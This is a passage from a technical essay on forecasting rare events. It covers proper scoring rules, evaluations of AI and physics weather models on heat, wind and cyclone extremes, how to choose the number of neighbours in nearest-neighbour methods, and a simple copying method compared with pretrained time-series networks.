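This is smallest at c = 2.37, the mean of the outcomes above 2. A forecaster judged only on extremes therefore does best by forecasting an extreme every time, even though that forecast would be wrong about 98% of the time.

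Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. In their simulation, an ideal forecaster knew part of what determined each outcome, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to the ideal forecast. The extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the ideal forecaster. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error was 1.61 and the ideal forecaster's was 2.12. When outcomes were more predictable, because the ideal forecaster knew nearly everything that determined them, the ideal forecast had the lower error on the largest 5% too.

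Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and ran two checks. They compared GraphCast with HRES on occasions when both forecast a record, which selects cases by forecast rather than by outcome. They also varied the threshold for forecasting a record and compared how many records each model correctly forecast at a given rate of false alarms. HRES did better in both.

But the ranking of the models still depends heavily on the choice of score. On the 2022 forecasts, Biegert and colleagues found that HRES was the best model when they counted errors only when a record occurred. It was the worst of the four models at longer lead times when they used a threshold-weighted squared error, which includes all occasions but gives weight only to values beyond the old record. This second score penalises false alarms more than missed records. If the old record is 30 °C, forecasting 29 when the temperature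 reaches 31 adds a penalty of 1, while forecasting 31 when it reaches 29 adds a penalty of 3.

For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast 152, of which 53 came true. Aurora forecast 38, of which 27 came true. HRES might be preferable for someone who can protect a crop cheaply, and Aurora for someone who has to evacuate a town.

Another approach is to correct each model's systematic errors before scoring it, so that the score reflects only the information in its forecasts. A forecast that is always too mild can still be useful to someone who knows this. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) applied this method in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. On the 2020 data, GraphCast was more informative than HRES about records for every variable and lead time they tested. On the 2022 data, HRES did better at short lead times, and neither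 model was consistently better at longer ones. However, someone who uses the forecasts without correcting them may get less from them than these scores indicate.

### A single neighbour is a draw

The last row of the normal example describes a local model with k = 1. If a stored case matches the query perfectly, its outcome is a random draw from the same distribution as the new outcome. The model's forecasts therefore exceed 2 as often as the outcomes do, about once in 44 times, while the conditional mean never exceeds 2. A chart of these forecasts would look realistic, with peaks of the right height and frequency.

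But the peaks would come at the wrong times, because the draw carries no information about which occasions will be extreme. Its variance of 1 is therefore added to the squared error, on extremes as everywhere else. Averaging k perfect matches reduces this addition to 1/k, but it also removes the peaks. With k = 4, the forecast exceeds 2 only about once in 30,000 times. Producing a realistic number of extremes therefore doesn't show that a local model can predict them.

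The same arithmetic complicates a common defence of the networks. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that comparing HRES with a deterministic network is unfair, because the network estimates a mean and HRES simulates one possible course of the weather. The targets do differ, but if HRES were simply a random draw based on the same information, its squared error would be larger than that of the mean even on records, where it was in fact smaller.

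Something else must be helping HRES. It leans towards heat, forecasting 152 heat records for every 100 that occurred, although it forecast cold and wind records about as often as they occurred. The data used to check the 2022 forecasts come from the same ECMWF system, which Biegert and colleagues concede may favour HRES slightly. HRES may also have better information about records, or the networks may be even more cautious than the true conditional mean. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, HRES was furthest ahead in the first few days, when the weather is most predictable and a mean and a draw should be nearly the same, so aiming for the mean is unlikely to be the networks' only problem.

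The steady growth of the networks' errors is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, report a similar linear pattern across ten AI weather models and attribute it to the limits of training data. But the ideal forecaster in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows the same pattern. Its forecasts are too low by an average of 1.33 when the outcome is 2, and by an average of 2 when the outcome is 3, because part of every extreme is unpredictable. The faster growth of the networks' errors compared with those of HRES still needs an explanation.

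### Fair scores for rare events

Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get their best expected result by stating what they really believe. Squared error over all occasions is fair to forecasts of a mean. For the probability of an event, such as a record, the usual choice is the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score}=(p-o)^2$$

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of a record is 10%. Forecasting 10% gives an expected score of 0.09, forecasting 0% gives 0.10, and forecasting 50% gives 0.25. Forecasting the true chance gives the best expected score. If we scored only the days when a record was broken, always forecasting 100% would get a perfect score.

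The Brier score ignores how far a record is broken. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score covers this by adding up Brier scores for every level above a threshold t:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_t^\infty\left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\right)^2dz$$

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and the indicator is 1 if the actual outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The score includes every occasion, so a forecaster who puts too much probability on extremes scores worse on ordinary days.

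A local model can give probabilities too, by reporting the share of its neighbours in which the event occurred. With one neighbour, the only possible forecasts are 0% and 100%. If the true chance is 10% and the neighbour is a perfect match, the expected Brier score is 0.18, which is worse than the 0.10 expected from always forecasting 0%. With ten such neighbours, it falls to 0.099.

Models can also be compared fairly on a subset of cases chosen by what was known beforehand. For the town on the river, one could compare them on storms with more than 80 mm of forecast rain. Comparing them only on storms that raised the river by more than 80 cm would favour models that exaggerate the rise.

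### Ensembles and the heat records of 2022

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same occasion, and the share of its members above a threshold gives a probability of exceeding that threshold. ECMWF has long made ensembles by running its physics simulation many times. Newer neural networks can also produce ensembles, because they are trained to predict the whole distribution of outcomes, not only the mean. Wessel and colleagues compared two such networks, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's 50-member ensemble over all land areas in 2022, using forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead.

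At 72 hours, WeatherNext2's Brier score for heat records was 24% lower than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. For milder extremes, the hottest 10% of temperatures for the place, month and hour, the improvements were 23% and 16%, so the networks' advantage did not shrink as events became rarer. Their probabilities were also more trustworthy. Records occurred 48% more often than the physics ensemble predicted, but about as often as WeatherNext2 predicted.

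Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2. This comparison includes only occasions when a record fell, so it favours any ensemble whose members are widely spread. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the physics ensemble, its share dropped to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble forecast too many records. By the Brier score, which counts false alarms, the correction closed only part of the gap, with an improvement of 14% compared with 24% for WeatherNext2.

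The result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's own estimates of current conditions, which contained 795,818 heat records. ERA5 contained 622,799, and the two sets had only 317,268 in common. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours, and the networks had the better one at 84 hours. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which are a more independent test, WeatherNext2 improved on the physics ensemble by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours.

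For heat, then, the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found does not extend to all neural networks. Olivetti, a researcher quoted by Tandon (2026) in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, had already described the networks in their study as an "older generation". The newer networks are still global models trained on past weather, most of it from ordinary days, so their results count against the idea that a global fit must do badly on extremes. The results do not show that these networks can extrapolate, because a local heat record may have plenty of precedents elsewhere, as the Dubai rain did. Wessel and colleagues do not claim that they can, and their test covers one variable in one year.

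### Wind, cold and tropical cyclones

Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers in November 2026. For extremes within the range of past data, they found good agreement that neural networks mostly predict temperature and tropical cyclone paths better than physics models do. For record-breaking events, they found that physics models still do better. This finding about records is based on a handful of papers, chiefly the one by Zhang and colleagues, and almost all of these tested deterministic networks. The review excluded preprints, including the study by Wessel and colleagues. Messori and colleagues call for independent tests of ensembles on records, which they say are largely lacking.

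Wind is harder for networks to predict than temperature, because the strongest gusts are confined to small areas that averaging smooths out. The review describes a regional network called Bris that forecast strong winds over Norway better than ECMWF's model, but missed the strongest winds near the centre of Storm Poly. Similarly, the table of 2022 records shows that the three networks missed at least 90% of wind records.

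Findings on cold conflict, even for the same event. For the February 2021 Texas freeze, one study in the review found that Aurora matched an American physics model a day ahead but fell increasingly behind it by day seven. Another found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat HRES on the same storm at several lead times. At high latitudes, physics models have often done better on temperature extremes in general. GenCast, the network behind WeatherGen, had better Brier scores than the physics ensemble for extreme cold and high winds, but its developers ran that test, which did not assess record-breaking events separately.

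Neural networks were also known to forecast the strength of tropical cyclones poorly, but newer systems have improved. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, a network ensemble trained partly on a dedicated cyclone database. It forecast intensity better than specialised regional physics models, despite its much coarser grid. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 tropical cyclones and reports that the two operational networks it tested improved on the physics ensemble by more near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. Neither result settles how well networks would forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data.

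## How many neighbours should a prediction use, and does rarity change the answer?

How well a local model predicts rare events depends largely on the number of neighbours it uses, k. As the river example showed, a larger k reduces variance but increases bias. The best k balances the two and is smaller where past cases are scarce.

### Deriving the best k

Suppose there are n past cases with d inputs each. Let p be the density of cases near the query, so that a small region of volume v around it holds a share pv of them. A ball of radius r has a volume proportional to $r^d$ and so contains about $npr^d$ cases, ignoring a constant factor. The radius that holds k cases is therefore

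$$r_k\approx\left(\frac{k}{np}\right)^{1/d}$$

Now suppose that the conditional mean never changes by more than L per unit of distance. The mean outcome for any neighbour then differs from the one for the query by at most $Lr_k$, so the bias of the average is no larger than that. If each outcome has noise variance σ², averaging k of them leaves a variance of σ²/k. Together,

$$\text{expected squared error}\ \le\ L^2\left(\frac{k}{np}\right)^{2/d}+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

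The noise in the new outcome adds a further σ², but that is the same for every k. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best value:

$$k^*=\left(\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{2L^2}\right)^{d/(d+2)}(np)^{2/(d+2)}$$

At the best k, k\*, the error bound is (1 + d/2)σ²/k\*. A drop in density therefore lowers k\* and raises the lowest attainable error bound by the same factor.

The derivation assumes that the slope is limited. Chen and Shah say this kind of smoothness is what makes nearest-neighbour regression work, and warn that it can be hard to verify in a real data set. The slope can also differ from place to place, which is why Banerjee and Sarkar say that "no fixed value of k can be right everywhere". Differences in density would be a reason to vary k even if the slope were the same throughout.

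### Dense and sparse regions

Suppose a single input ranges over an interval 4 units long, with 10,000 past cases. About 99% of them lie in one half of the interval, where the density is 0.5, and 1% lie in the other, where it is 0.005. With one input, a neighbourhood of k cases is k/(np) wide, where n is the number of past cases and p is the local density. For k = 50, the width is 0.01 in the dense half and 1.0 in the sparse half.

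If the neighbours are spread evenly on both sides of a query, their average distance from it is a quarter of the width, so the bias is at most L/4 times the width, where L is the maximum slope. The table shows the limits on the squared error for L = 4 and a noise variance of 1.

| k | Width, dense half | Error, dense half | Width, sparse half | Error, sparse half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.002 | 0.091 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
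| 50 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 1.0 | 1.02 |
| 232 | 0.046 | 0.0065 | – | – |

The best k is 232 in the dense half and 11 in the sparse half. In general, with one input, a hundredfold drop in density cuts the best k by a factor of 21.5 (100 to the power 2/3) and raises the lowest attainable limit on the error by the same factor, here from 0.0065 to 0.14. So even with an ideal k, a local model is weakest on rare cases. Two cells in the table are empty because with k = 232, a query in the sparse half would use all 100 cases there and 132 ordinary ones.

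The best neighbourhood is 4.6 times as wide where data are sparse as where they are dense. Using a fixed number of neighbours, k, makes the neighbourhood 100 times as wide, and using a fixed width keeps it the same.

### Choosing k by average error

Practitioners usually choose k by cross-validation. They hold back some of the cases, predict them with several values of k, and keep the value with the lowest average error. In the example above, averaging over all queries gives a best k of 50. This makes the error limit three times as high as it needs to be for ordinary queries, and seven times as high for rare ones. Including the rare queries lowers the best k from 232 to 50, but because they are only 1% of the total, k is still too high for them.

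The two-regime example, with 980 ordinary cases and 20 stress cases, has the same problem. The correct prediction for the stress query at x = +1 is −1. As k grows, the model's prediction changes as follows.

| k | 10 | 20 | 50 | 510 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | −1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0 |

The next ten neighbours after the ten exact matches are the other stress cases, whose outcomes of +1 cancel those of the first ten. All further neighbours are ordinary cases. At k = 510, the local model makes almost exactly the same wrong prediction as the linear model.

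Without noise, k = 10 would still predict perfectly in cross-validation. But suppose that every outcome includes noise with variance 1. An ordinary query has 490 exact matches, so averaging many of them reduces its error. The average squared error over all queries, excluding the noise in the new outcomes, is 0.10 at k = 10 and reaches its minimum of 0.069 at k = 27. But at k = 27 the model predicts 0.26 for the stress query instead of −1, and its expected squared error under stress is 1.6, compared with 0.1 at k = 10.

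A rule of thumb avoids cross-validation by setting k to the square root of n. Here that gives about 32, which is no better for the stress query. Anava and Levy (2017) note in *k\*-Nearest Neighbors* that this rule often gives poor results.

### Casdagli's plots

In a Santa Fe Institute working paper, Casdagli (1991) proposed using the curve of error against k to find out how much of the irregularity in a time series comes from chaos with only a few variables, and how much from randomness or from a system with very many variables.

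The method uses the last few values of a series to predict the next one. For each test forecast, it fits a linear regression to the k most similar past states. These regressions differ from forecast to forecast when k is small, but become a single global linear model once k includes the whole record. Plotting the average forecast error against k shows how local the model should be. In a companion paper, Casdagli (1991) applied the method to measurements from coupled diodes, turbulent fluids and flames, and compared the results with separate estimates of the number of variables involved.

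According to *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods*, which describes the TISEAN software package, a prediction error that is lowest with large neighbourhoods means that a linear process with random shocks describes the data best, while an error that is lowest with small ones supports a nonlinear, almost deterministic rule.

A minimum at a moderate k is harder to interpret. Smith (1994), in *Local optimal prediction*, plotted prediction error against k for a chaotic laser and for a model of sunspot numbers driven by random shocks. Both curves had their minimum at k = 20. Local fits helped with the sunspot model because it was nonlinear, even though it was not deterministic. A minimum at a moderate k is therefore evidence that a system is nonlinear, but we can infer little from it about whether the system is deterministic.

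The main limitation of these plots for rare events is that each point averages over all test forecasts. A separate curve for queries with unusual inputs could show whether those queries need a smaller k. Selecting queries by their outcomes instead would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

### The S-map

Instead of changing the number of neighbours, a modeller can keep every case and change how quickly the weights fall with distance. The ecologist George Sugihara introduced a widely used version in 1994, the S-map. *System Level Analysis and Management of Orbital Debris Using Empirical Dynamic Modeling* (2026), which applies it to space debris, gives the weight of case j as

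$$w_j=\exp\left(-\theta\,\frac{d_j}{\bar d}\right)$$

where $d_j$ is the distance of case j from the query and $\bar d$ is the average distance of all cases from it. A weighted linear regression then makes the forecast. With θ = 0, all cases count equally and the model is global. As θ increases, the forecast depends more and more on the nearest cases. Researchers compare forecast skill across values of θ, and if the best skill occurs above zero, they conclude that the system is nonlinear and that its behaviour depends on its current state.

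In the two-regime example without noise, applying these weights to the squared errors gives the following predictions for the stress query.

| θ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.96 | 0.14 | −0.51 | −0.98 |

Mild locality is not enough, because 980 small weights still add up to a large total. The stress query is on average 5.1 units from the stored cases, and an ordinary query only 1.1. Because the weighting divides each distance by this average, the weights for the same θ fall nearly five times more slowly around the stress query. This rightly widens the neighbourhood where data are sparse, but a modeller who picks one θ by its average skill has the same difficulty as with a single k.

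### Choosing k for each query

Smith measured how much the best number of neighbours, k, varies from one forecast to the next. The data were 1,024 noisy observations of the Ikeda map, a simple chaotic system with two variables. On average, k = 32 gave the smallest error, but among the values 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, it was the most accurate in only 27% of forecasts. Values of 16 and 64 were each the most accurate in 23%.

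To choose k for a query, Smith took about eight of the closest past states, removed each in turn, and predicted it from the others with various values of k. Using the k with the smallest estimated error often helped, but a few bad choices raised the overall root-mean-square error. Smith therefore chose k more cautiously, looking for a minimum in the estimated error close to the best fixed k. On the laser data, with 8,192 past states and forecasts four steps ahead, this reduced the mean absolute error by 6% and the median by 10% compared with the best fixed k.

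These gains are modest, and the procedure is least dependable for rare queries, because the eight closest states may be far away and behave differently. Smith mentions that in regions with very little data, a simpler method, copying the outcome of the single nearest neighbour, can predict much better than fitting a line. *Evolutionary Adaptive Neighborhood Learning* (2026) warns that methods that learn a separate k for each stored case can overfit, because the k that worked for one case may have done so by chance.

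#### Using the density

Another way to choose k is to set it from the density near the query. Cannings, Berrett and Samworth (2017), in *Local nearest neighbour classification with applications to semi-supervised learning*, studied classifiers, which predict a category by a majority vote among the neighbours. If extreme inputs are rare enough and there are at least five inputs, a fixed k gives an error rate above the best possible one of about

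$$\frac{B_1}{k}+B_2\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{4/d}$$

where B₁ and B₂ are constants that depend on the data. Both terms come from queries near the boundary between the two categories, where the vote is close. When extreme inputs are more common, however, Cannings and colleagues found that the sparse tails can contribute most of the error. Using fewer neighbours there lets the error shrink as $n^{-4/(d+4)}$ under much weaker conditions, for any number of inputs.

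Their classifier estimates the density from unlabelled cases, whose inputs are known but whose categories are not. For one input, the theory requires at least on the order of $n^{2.5}$ unlabelled cases for $n$ labelled ones, which would be 100,000 for 100 labelled cases.

Zhao and Lai (2019), in *Minimax Rate Optimal Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification and Regression*, avoid the need for extra data. They count the past cases within a fixed distance of the query, call the count m, and set

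$$k=\left\lfloor K\,m^{4/(d+4)}\right\rfloor+1$$

Here K is a constant, and the brackets mean rounding down. With one input and K = 0.5, a query with 1,000 cases nearby uses 126 neighbours, and one with 10 uses 4. The exponent is larger than the 2/(d+2) derived above because Zhao and Lai assume a smoother relation, so errors from neighbours on opposite sides of the query partly cancel.

They calculated the benefit of setting k by the local count for an input with an exponential distribution, which has a long, thin tail. The guaranteed error falls as $N^{-0.8}$, where N is the number of cases, compared with $N^{-0.5}$ when k is the same for every query. A hundred times more data therefore reduces the guaranteed error about 40-fold instead of tenfold.

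Zhao and Lai also proved that no method, including neural networks, can guarantee a faster rate than $N^{-0.8}$ under the same assumptions. Sparse regions are therefore difficult for global models too. To do better, a global model has to assume something beyond smoothness, for instance that the same formula holds in both the dense and the sparse region. The model can then learn about rare cases from ordinary ones, but its predictions for rare cases will be misleading if the assumption is wrong.

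Even adapting k doesn't help where the density is extremely low, because the nearest cases are too far away to be useful. In their proof, Zhao and Lai count every query there as a possible mistake rather than bounding the error of individual classifications.

#### Weighing noise against distance

Anava and Levy choose both the number of neighbours and their weights separately for each query. Their method looks for weights $\alpha_i$, none of them negative and adding up to one, that minimise

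$$C\sqrt{\sum_i\alpha_i^2}+L\sum_i\alpha_i d_i$$

C reflects the size of the noise, and L is again the steepest possible slope. The square root is smallest when the weight is spread over many cases, and the other sum is smallest when all of it goes to the nearest one. Anava and Levy proved that the best weights fall in a straight line with distance and then stop:

$$\alpha_i\ \propto\ \max\left(0,\ \lambda-\frac{L}{C}\,d_i\right)$$

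The algorithm adds neighbours in order of distance and recalculates the cut-off λ each time. It stops when the next neighbour is beyond the cut-off.

In the river example, suppose the slope is at most 2 cm per millimetre and C is 40 cm. For the 85 mm storm, the algorithm uses only two neighbours, the storms of 80 and 100 mm, with weights of 0.69 and 0.31, and predicts 72 cm. For a storm of 25 mm, it uses all four light storms and predicts 5 cm. A fixed k of 4 with equal weights would also give 5 cm for the light storm, but only 43.5 cm for the heavy one. With high probability, the prediction error is at most the minimised sum, which is 46 cm for the heavy storm and 37 cm for the light one, so the forecast for the rarer storm is less certain by this measure.

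Anava and Levy tested the method on eight public data sets of 100 to 1,151 cases. It had the smallest average error on seven. On three of these, its lead over the next best method was statistically significant, and it improved on a kernel-weighted average by between 4% and 9%. On one data set, it used anywhere from 2 to 24 neighbours.

These tests did not score rare cases separately. Anava and Levy chose the ratio L/C by cross-validation on the average error, then used it for every query. If rare conditions have a steeper slope than ordinary ones, a ratio chosen this way will still give them too many neighbours. They mention an earlier text classification method that makes k proportional to the size of each category, so smaller categories use fewer neighbours.

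Noisy outcomes can be a reason to use more neighbours. *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* (Balsubramani, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that adds neighbours until their votes clearly favour one category, so it uses more neighbours where outcomes are noisy. It did about as well as the best fixed number of neighbours, and sometimes better.

Rare conditions may be both sparser, which lowers k\*, and noisier, which raises it. With one input, k\* depends much more on density than on noise. Noise variance would have to rise 10,000-fold to cancel the effect of a hundredfold drop in density.

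### High winds in Croatia

The Croatian weather service has tested the effect of k on real forecasts. Violent winds disrupt the country's traffic and power production several times a year. The service corrects its computer forecasts by finding past forecasts that resemble the current one, called analogues, and using the wind speeds that stations measured on those occasions. *Enhancing High Wind Speed Event Prediction through Adaptive Analog Ensemble Sizing* (Lozuk, Odak Plenković and Vujec, 2024) varies k, the number of analogues, for forecasts up to 72 hours ahead.

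Fifteen analogues generally worked best. For the highest wind categories, using fewer could give better results because the forecasts then underestimated the wind less. Lozuk and colleagues suggest varying the number of analogues with the situation.

This agrees with the theory. Suppose only six past occasions resemble the current storm, each with winds of 30 m/s. An average over 15 analogues must then include nine milder ones. If those had winds of 20 m/s, the forecast is 24 m/s, while the six good matches alone would give 30 m/s.

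The reduced underestimation could have another cause. An average over fewer cases reaches high values more often, but these peaks may come at the wrong times, as with forecasts copied from one random past outcome. Separating the two explanations would require counting false alarms as well as missed storms. The study still supports the narrower point that the best k for all winds is not necessarily the best for strong ones.

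### Many inputs

Most of the examples so far have had only one or two inputs. With more, close neighbours become scarce everywhere, a problem statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. If 10,000 cases are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube that holds 50 of them has a side of 0.005 with one input, 0.07 with two, 0.35 with five and 0.59 with ten. With ten inputs, then, the 50 "neighbours" of a query span more than half the range of every input, and even a cube that holds a single case has a side of 0.40.

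Having more inputs also weakens the link between density and the best k. With ten inputs, a hundredfold drop in density only about halves k\*, and a 2.5-fold increase in noise variance would cancel that. Using fewer neighbours for rare cases therefore matters most when there are few inputs. With many inputs, ordinary cases also lack close neighbours, and changing k helps little.

The same arithmetic determines how long a record must be to contain a good match. If two states have a one in ten chance of agreeing on each feature, and the features are independent, they have a one in 1,000 chance of agreeing on three features and one in 10³⁰ on thirty. *Searching for analogues, how long must we wait?* (Van Den Dool, 1994) derives a relation of this kind between the length of a weather record, the closeness of the best match, and the number of independent features in the area. It would take about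 10³⁰ years to find two weather patterns that match within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere. Lorenz's earlier estimate of 140 years was for a far looser match.

Van Den Dool concluded that with 10 to 100 years of data, forecasters can hope to find good analogues only over small areas, or if they compare just two or three features. Forecasters can also combine several past patterns into an artificial analogue that resembles the present more closely than any one of them does. Such combinations clearly did better than natural analogues in at least one application, inferring surface weather in the United States from the air flow higher up.

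When no past case closely matches the present one, the nearest cases may have had very different outcomes. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article on a US government climate site, describes this problem in a forecast of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The forecast used six past cases whose later courses differed widely, and the article attributes this to the lack of close matches. It adds that any method of selecting matches ignores some relevant information. Even a nearly perfect match would eventually fail, because small differences in the ocean and atmosphere often grow quickly.

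This growth of small differences is characteristic of chaos, but the number of variables in a system may limit prediction from past states more than chaos does. Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012) argue this in *The prediction of future from the past*, using Kac's lemma, a theorem about the average time a system takes to return to a set of states. That time is the inverse of the share of time the system spends in the set. A system that spends one step in 10,000 in some rare condition will return to it about once every 10,000 steps. If the match must also be close in many variables, the share becomes tiny and the wait correspondingly long.

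*k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) shows that the error of nearest-neighbour regression can depend on the dimension of the data near the query, which can be much smaller than the number of inputs. For example, three thermometers in one room supply three inputs, but their readings rise and fall together, so the data vary in little more than one dimension. The paper also gives a simple way to choose k for each query, which is to increase k until the variance, roughly 1/k, balances the squared distance to the kth neighbour.

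Choosing inputs well can also reduce the number of dimensions. Bialonski, Ansmann and Kantz (2015), in *Data-driven prediction and prevention of extreme events*, simulated a chain of 100 connected units, each with two variables. The units usually oscillate weakly, but occasionally a strong pulse starts somewhere and travels along the chain. Matching past states of the whole chain would mean comparing up to 200 variables. Instead, they predicted each unit separately from recent values of that unit and of the two units on either side, using at most 15 inputs.

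The researchers used a single nearest neighbour and a record of 100,000 time steps that contained only 13 pulses. In a test set with 66 pulses, the method predicted where they would start, how they would spread and when they would end "remarkably well", although it missed them when the forecast started too early. By nudging units whenever a forecast predicted a pulse, the researchers suppressed the pulses completely. So a local model can predict rare events from about a dozen examples, with k = 1. But the simulation followed fixed equations without noise, so copying one neighbour added no variance. The researchers also knew which units were connected and could choose the inputs to match.

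## Do nearest neighbours beat neural networks at forecasting time series?

A local model forecasts a time series, a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, by finding earlier stretches that resemble the latest one and using the values that followed them. The simplest version copies what followed the closest match, and it has beaten several large neural networks on simulated chaotic systems. Those systems keep returning to similar states, so their rare events need a separate test. In other experiments, which varied how often a pattern occurred in the training data, which model predicted better depended on the kind of pattern and on the neural network used.

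### Copying what came next

The networks in these comparisons are pretrained forecasting models. Their developers train them on large collections of series from many fields, then apply them to a new series without further training. All the model sees of the new series is a stretch of recent values, the context. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, started from an observation about one such model, Chronos. On chaotic series, it often found an earlier stretch of the context that resembled the latest values and repeated what had followed. They turned this habit into an algorithm with no trained parameters:

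1. Take the last D values of the context as the query.
2. Measure the Euclidean distance between the query and every earlier stretch of D values, leaving out the most recent ones.
3. Copy the values that followed the closest stretch. On reaching the end of the context, go back to the start of the copied part and repeat it.

Suppose the context is 2, 5, 9, 4, 1, 6, 2, 5 and D = 2. The last two values match the first two, so the forecast is 9, 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, and then 9 again.

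This is nearest-neighbour prediction with k = 1, in which each case consists of D consecutive values. A single reading of 5 could belong to a rise or a fall, but 2 followed by 5 is a rise. A theorem by Floris Takens extends this idea by showing that enough consecutive readings of one variable can stand in for the unmeasured variables. The S-map and simplex projection, a 1990 method that averages the outcomes of several matches, both rest on this theorem.

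Language models contain circuits that do something similar with words. After seeing A followed by B, such a circuit predicts B the next time A appears. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that this is why models trained on text can forecast numbers. A pretrained network such as Chronos is a global model, but it may use its parameters to find and copy a near match. If it does, comparing Chronos with copying is partly a comparison of two nearest-neighbour methods.

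### Tests on 135 chaotic systems

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but small differences between two states grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time is how long such a difference takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Zhang and Gilpin used a public collection of 135 simulated chaotic systems with three to six variables each, from fields such as neuroscience and climate science. They recorded 30 points per Lyapunov time. From each of 20 random starting points in every system, they gave each method a context of 512 points and asked it to forecast the next 300.

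The other models were Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE and Moirai, which have between 11 million and 500 million parameters, and DynaMix, a small network pretrained on chaotic systems. Copying had the lowest average error, and its forecasts best matched the overall distribution of the system's states. It also beat simplex projection, so a single neighbour did better here than a weighted average of several. Copying needed about a millionth of the computation that Chronos did.

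The table shows results for some of the models after Zhang and Gilpin added random noise to the data. The valid prediction time is, in Lyapunov times, how long a forecast stays close to the truth. The squared errors are for series with a variance of 1, so always forecasting the mean would give an error of about 1.

| Method | Valid prediction time, 0.1% noise | Valid prediction time, 10% noise | Squared error at one Lyapunov time, 0.1% noise |
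|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2.17 | 1.04 | 0.18 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| TimesFM | 1.07 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

With 10% noise, copying kept its lead but lost half its valid prediction time, while TimesFM lost only a sixth. This fits the earlier finding that a single neighbour passes all its noise on to the forecast.

The main error measure in the study favours copying in long forecasts. It is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error:

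$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{200}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{|x_t-\hat x_t|}{|x_t|+|\hat x_t|}$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual value, $\hat x_t$ the forecast and T the number of steps. Zhang and Gilpin rescaled every series to a mean of zero. A forecast of exactly zero therefore always scores 200 on this measure, the worst possible result. If the values follow a bell curve, a past value picked at random scores about 144 on average. Squared error reverses the ranking, giving 1 for the mean and 2 for the random value. TimesFM and Time-MoE, both trained on squared error, drift towards the mean in long forecasts. Forecasting the mean is sensible once a chaotic system has become unpredictable, but this measure penalises it heavily.

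But copying's lead does not depend on this measure. Zhang and Gilpin also found copying ahead on squared and absolute error, and the table shows a clear advantage after one Lyapunov time, when the systems are still fairly predictable.

### Where copying lost

Chronos forecast more accurately than copying when the context was short. A short context may contain no good match to copy, and Chronos can then continue the local trend. Its accuracy stopped improving at 512 points, the longest context it can use, while copying kept improving with longer contexts.

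Copying was also less accurate than a neural network in some tests on larger systems. Zhang and Gilpin tested the methods on a simulated turbulent flow, heart recordings, measurements from 28 connected electronic circuits, and 23 simulated oscillators that influence one another. For each test, the table compares copying with the most accurate network over 50 steps.

| Data | Absolute error: copying | Absolute error: best network | Squared error: copying | Squared error: best network |
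|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow | 0.403 | 0.382 | 0.322 | 0.278 |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.684 | 0.916 | 0.851 |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| Oscillators | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Moirai, the smallest of the five general-purpose models, was usually the best network, but Chronos was best on the circuits. No network did as well overall as copying, which ranked in the top three on every task and measure. On the heart recordings, copying had the lowest absolute error but not the lowest squared error. Since squaring gives large misses more weight, copying was probably close most of the time and far off when the match was bad. Most of these gaps are small compared with the variation between individual forecasts.

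A bad match can be easy to construct. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of a regular wave whose swings grow in the early part of the record. The latest stretch resembles one from that early part, so copying what followed it predicts that the swings will grow again. Chronos made this mistake. Chronos-Bolt, which relies more on the recent past, forecast the series much better, although Chronos did better on a perfectly regular wave.

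### Why a longer record helps

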